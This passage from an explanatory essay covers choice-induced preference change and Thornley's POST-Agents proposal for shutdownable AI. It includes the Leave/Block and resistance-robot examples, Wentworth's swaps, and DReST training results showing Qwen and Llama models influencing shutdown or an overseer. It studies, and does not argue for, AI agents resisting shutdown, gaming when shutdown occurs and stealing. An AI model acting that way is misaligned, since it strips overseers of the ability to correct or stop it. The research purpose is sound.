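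Qiu (2015), in *Completing incomplete preferences*, connects the two explanations. In Qiu's model, people start with incomplete preferences and try to complete them, which makes them ask more for a thing they own than they would pay for it. The same process produces present bias, where people give extra weight to immediate rewards. Qiu also designed a way to measure incompleteness that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully, and the experimental results fitted the model. If Qiu is right, the difference between buying and selling prices appears while people are completing their preferences, so it doesn't show that they had a settled preference beforehand.

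### Does choosing change what people like?

Psychologists have studied more directly whether choices change preferences, beginning in 1956, when Jack Brehm asked 225 women to rate household products such as toasters and coffee makers. Each woman then chose one of two products to keep, and later rated them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the first ratings had been close. Psychologists call the change in the difference between the two ratings the "spread". Brehm took it as a sign that people reduce the discomfort of a hard decision by revising their opinions.

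In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the spread can grow without any change in preferences. For half a century, most researchers had accepted that it showed such a change. Suppose a woman's real opinion of a toaster is 6 and of a coffee maker 4, but her ratings are imprecise and she happens to give both a 5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. Her second ratings are, on average, 6 and 4, so the spread has grown by two points even though her preferences haven't changed.

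Chen and Risen tested this with a group that rated everything twice before choosing. The choice came too late to affect either set of ratings, yet the second ratings still shifted in favour of the items people later chose. Izuma and Murayama (2013) produced the same pattern in simulations with fixed preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) later found an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof and showed that fixed preferences don't always produce a positive spread, but they agreed that Brehm's design was flawed.

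Researchers can correct for the flaw by comparing people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate. Choosing does seem to change how much people like things, but by less than the uncorrected experiments suggested.

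Another method prevents the choice from reflecting any earlier preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed by too quickly to read, but no names were shown. The researchers then told participants which destination they had "chosen", and the participants later rated it higher than before. Their ratings didn't rise when a computer made the choice. This is close to an agent with a gap choosing at random, because nothing about the options led people to one destination over the other.

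The evidence is mixed on whether the change depends on memory. Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found that patients with amnesia changed their rankings of art prints after choosing between them, even though they couldn't remember the choices. That would suggest a real change, but the study used the design that Chen and Risen later criticised. Salti and colleagues (2014) controlled for that flaw and found a real effect, which was strongly related to whether people remembered their choices. Some of the change may therefore depend on remembering past choices, much as a resolute agent's refusal of A− does.

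These experiments show that making a choice can really change a person's preferences, but they provide little evidence of how often this closes a gap. Someone who rates two products equally may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. The change in ratings may also be too small to decide the next choice, just as a slight increase in the musician's liking for music could leave the gap open.

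There is also little reason to expect the same mechanism in artificial agents. Brehm's explanation relies on discomfort after a hard choice, and an agent can follow the Caprice Rule or DSM without feeling any. An agent that kept learning from records of its own choices might develop a similar bias in another way. If the records showed it keeping B and refusing A− many times, without the reasons, it could learn to favour B wherever the two appeared. Training like that used by Cullen and colleagues works against this, because it rewards an agent less for repeating the same choice.

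## Whether the open options or the path taken matter for shutdown

A trajectory is one possible life of an AI agent, from start to shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. An agent that cares about paperclips would prefer a short life with five paperclips to an equally short one with four. It would have a preference gap between either short life and a long one with a thousand paperclips.

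Indifference between a longer and a shorter life would be too fragile, since slightly improving the longer life could lead the agent to resist shutdown, and slightly improving the shorter one could lead it to seek shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that, under fairly mild conditions, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether anyone presses their shutdown button. The more patient they are, the more they will give up now to influence whether it is pressed later.

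If trammelling really filled the gaps between lengths, Thornley's agent would be back in this position. It is less obvious what would happen if the agent only acted as if they were filled.

### Swaps that leave the odds unchanged

Wentworth thinks only the resulting behaviour matters. Suppose nobody presses the shutdown button in outcomes A and A+, but somebody does in B. To turn A outcomes into A+ by trading A for B in some situations and B for A+ in others, the agent has to cause button presses in the former and prevent them in the latter.

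Suppose people would press the button in 50 situations out of 100. The agent prevents 30 of those presses and causes 30 others that people didn't want. It still shuts down 50 times, but in only 20 of the 50 situations where people wanted it to. When a commenter asked what was wrong with trammelling if the odds of shutdown stayed the same, the answer was that the button is there to let people choose when to use it.

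Petersen looks at which options are open. If several relevant options are permissible and the agent lacks a preference between them, it won't try to shift probability from one to another. His results on trammelling imply that the best available life of each length stays open if lives of the same length form one group. He therefore claims that trammelling doesn't remove the gaps in the agent's revealed preferences.

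This is a good answer to the worry that the agent will try to live longer overall. It doesn't deal with Wentworth's swaps, because they leave the total chance of each length unchanged. An agent with no reason to make shutdown more or less likely can still have a reason to change the cases in which it happens. Wentworth wanted to see what an agent following DSM would do if it could commit in advance to trades that might or might not come up. He remained unsure whether Petersen had solved the problem.

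### Leave and Block

Thornley argues that an agent of the right kind already prefers not to resist shutdown. In his example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it blocks the button, it gives up one paperclip at the first step but makes a second step much more likely.

| | Paperclips if it shuts down after one step | Paperclips if it shuts down after two steps | Expected total |
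|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (probability 0.9) | 1 + 2 = 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (probability 0.1) | 0 + 2 = 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected total of paperclips would block the shutdown button. Blocking has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer life more likely. For either length of life, an agent makes one more paperclip by leaving the button alone. An agent with a preferential gap between the two lengths doesn't count a better chance of the longer life as a gain.

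Thornley calls the resulting condition Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. He derives it from POST and some further assumptions, including that agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference among. He gives the example of an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to pick your flavour. If you like all the flavours on the wheel, you wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias it.

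Trammelling might make the agent prefer the two-step life with two paperclips to the one-step life with one. Thornley argues that the agent would still choose Leave over Block, because it strictly prefers Leave and trammelling can't overturn a strict preference.

That reply works for as-if completion. It is less secure if the agent really comes to rank lives of different lengths and then maximises expected utility. Suppose it values each life by its paperclips, minus some number *k* if the life lasts two steps. Leave is then worth 1.2 − 0.1*k*, and Block is worth 1.8 − 0.9*k*:

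- If *k* is below 0.75, the agent blocks the button.
- If *k* is 1, it leaves the button alone at this price, but would block it if that cost less than 0.8 paperclips.
- If *k* is 2, it won't pay to influence shutdown in either direction, but only while the second step is worth exactly two paperclips.
- If *k* is above 2, it would pay to shut down sooner.

A real preference change of this kind would therefore bring back the original problem. An agent that picks the longer life only because of an option it turned down earlier may have no such exchange rate between lengths. It becomes dangerous if its habit of picking the longer life extends to gambles, so that it will also give something up for a better chance of that life.

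In 2023, Thornley gave a reason to doubt that trammelling could spread this way. For that to happen, the agent would first have to choose between getting the one-step life for certain and getting the two-step life for certain, and only later choose between Leave and Block. At the first choice, it would have to give zero probability to lives that it later considers possible. But an agent that updates by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. Thornley said this thinking was new and he wasn't yet confident in it. Even if he is right, the argument covers only preferences that come from the agent's earlier choices, and training could still create a preference for longer lives directly.

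### When resistance costs nothing

Neutrality rules out Block because the agent loses a paperclip by blocking the button. If it lost nothing, it would make one paperclip in a one-step life and three in a two-step life, whether or not it blocked. Neutrality would then allow either choice, and an agent that picks at random when it has no preference would sometimes block.

A commenter raised this objection in reply to Thornley, suggesting that an agent might seize control of its button without using any resources, or by using only resources that would matter after the first possible shutdown. A loss that comes only after that point is enough to rule out simple blocking. If blocking loses nothing at the first step and one paperclip at the second, Leave is as good for the short life and better for the long one. But Wentworth's swaps improve some of the longer lives, which could outweigh a late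 loss.

The commenter also worried that a wide gap allows but doesn't require the agent to refuse swaps that make B slightly worse. They also worried that training is too approximate to produce gaps as strict as the plan needs.

Thornley thinks an agent will rarely be able to resist shutdown without using time, energy or computing power that it could put toward its goals. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests giving agents several independent means of shutdown, so that they are unlikely to block them all by accident. Where resistance takes very few resources, he expects it to be easy to notice, because hiding it would take more. People could also make resistance worse for an agent's goals, for example by refusing to trade with agents they catch resisting.

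### An agent with complete preferences in deployment

Thornley's 2025 paper, as revised in 2026, gives incomplete preferences a smaller role than the 2023 debate did. He has renamed his idea from the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, which he now considers "a terrible name", to the POST-Agents Proposal. He notes that "POST-agents' preferences are complete in deployment."

A competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. People might shut it down even if it resists, or leave it running even if it doesn't resist. Each option therefore gives some probability to every run length. Thornley argues that the agent will have gaps in its preferences only between options that cover different run lengths, and that it meets such options in training.

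For the choices the agent meets in deployment, he derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. The agent adds up its expected utilities for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. If a paperclip counts equally at both lengths, Leave scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Block scores 0 + 2 = 2. This gives a complete ranking of the available options, and the agent still has no reason to give anything up for a longer life.

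If Thornley is right, much of the trammelling debate doesn't apply to deployed agents. Such an agent has no preferential gaps between the options it will actually face, so past choices can't trammel its choices among them. Complete preferences would also be harmless unless they gave the agent a reason to change its chance of survival.

Wentworth's swaps remain a problem, however. Thornley discusses a closely related problem that earlier work on shutdown called "managing the news". Suppose an agent has made $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. On one result, it will run until the later of two shutdown times and earn nothing more. On the other, people will probably shut it down at the earlier time, but if they don't, it will earn another $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown if the second result comes up.

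| | Shuts down early with $2 | Shuts down late with $2 | Shuts down late with $5 | Average if it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free, because the robot raises the average for the longer life and changes nothing for the shorter one. If the robot costs $1, the agent does worse at both lengths and doesn't build it. If a dollar counts equally at either length, an agent following Neutrality+ builds the robot when it costs less than about 42 cents.

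Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. Once the agent knows the result of the toss, it has nothing to gain by resisting at either length, so it won't sacrifice anything to do so. To manage the news, it must bind itself before the toss. He thinks this will usually require some sacrifice, and that people will usually be able to see the methods that require the least.

But Thornley also relies on agents sticking to plans, which lets them avoid money pumps without completing their preferences. An agent that would carry out a plan even against its later preferences wouldn't need a robot, because it could decide before the toss to resist if the second result came up. An agent that took the Conservative Approach would drop such a plan, because it would prefer not to resist once it knew the result. Thornley's proposal therefore depends on agents using the Conservative Approach,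 a weaker kind of resolute choice.

### Training agents to choose a length at random

On Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent can learn to lack a preference between lengths by learning to choose between them at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), using simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. Their reward function, DReST, gives an agent less reward for choosing a length it has chosen often before.

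The agent plays the same grid many times. Its basic reward in each run is the coins it collects as a share of those available in a life of the length it chose. DReST multiplies this by λ^(n − (i − 1)/k), where λ is between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of lengths available. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05.

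The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible. Trammelling is also unlikely within training, since the agent has no record of what it turned down.

Random choice between lengths could reflect either indifference or a preference gap. An agent that keeps choosing evenly as the coins change has a preference gap. Adding coins to the longer life gives an agent trained with DReST no reason to choose that life more often, because DReST divides the coins it collects by the most it could have collected at that length.

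The researchers measure the agent's NEUTRALITY and USEFULNESS. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two lengths. USEFULNESS is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The simple agents in the 2025 experiments learned to do well on both.

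In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks that learn by trial and error and to language models. In grid worlds they hadn't been trained on, the networks scored about 0.75 on NEUTRALITY, the score an agent would get by choosing one length a little under four times in five. Their USEFULNESS was 11% or 18% higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

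They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option at each of two lengths of life. In new tasks, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer life fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always avoided the worse option at each length.

USEFULNESS doesn't penalise an agent for choosing a short life when a longer one would achieve far more. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax", because a neutral agent keeps choosing at random between the two however many coins the longer life offers. Thornley replies that deployed agents can still invest for the future. Under Neutrality+, an agent would give up $1 now for $3 later if it might survive to collect the money.

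But it would also ignore how its actions affect its survival. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing raises its chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. The neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it a dollar richer than earning honestly would, whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley points out that people could then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

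### Do the trained models pay to influence shutdown?

The grid-world measures don't test whether an agent would give something up to change its chances of shutdown. A July 2026 revision of the paper by Cullen and colleagues reports such a test for the language models. As with Leave and Block, influencing shutdown in this test raises the model's expected score overall but lowers its score at each length. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so these gambles were new to them.

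| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far that learning to choose randomly between lengths also makes a model less willing to pay for a particular length. However, Neutrality requires that the model never pay. A model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay, but one that sampled its answers would still pay between a fifth and a third of the time. By Thornley's definition, the sampling model has no preference between paying and not paying, but Neutrality requires it to prefer not paying.

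*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports control tests. When influencing shutdown didn't affect its score, Qwen was close to indifferent, so resistance to shutdown could be a real problem for a model like this in such cases. When influencing shutdown improved its score at each length, Qwen favoured doing so. Llama tended to avoid it in both cases, which suggests that it had partly learned to do so regardless of the effect on its score. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to get a longer life 91% of the time before training and 47% of the time after.

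None of these tests gives a model a history of options it has turned down, so they can't show whether past choices would trammel it. The payment test also offers only shifts towards later shutdown. A model could pass it and still make Wentworth's swaps, which keep the overall chance of shutdown the same.
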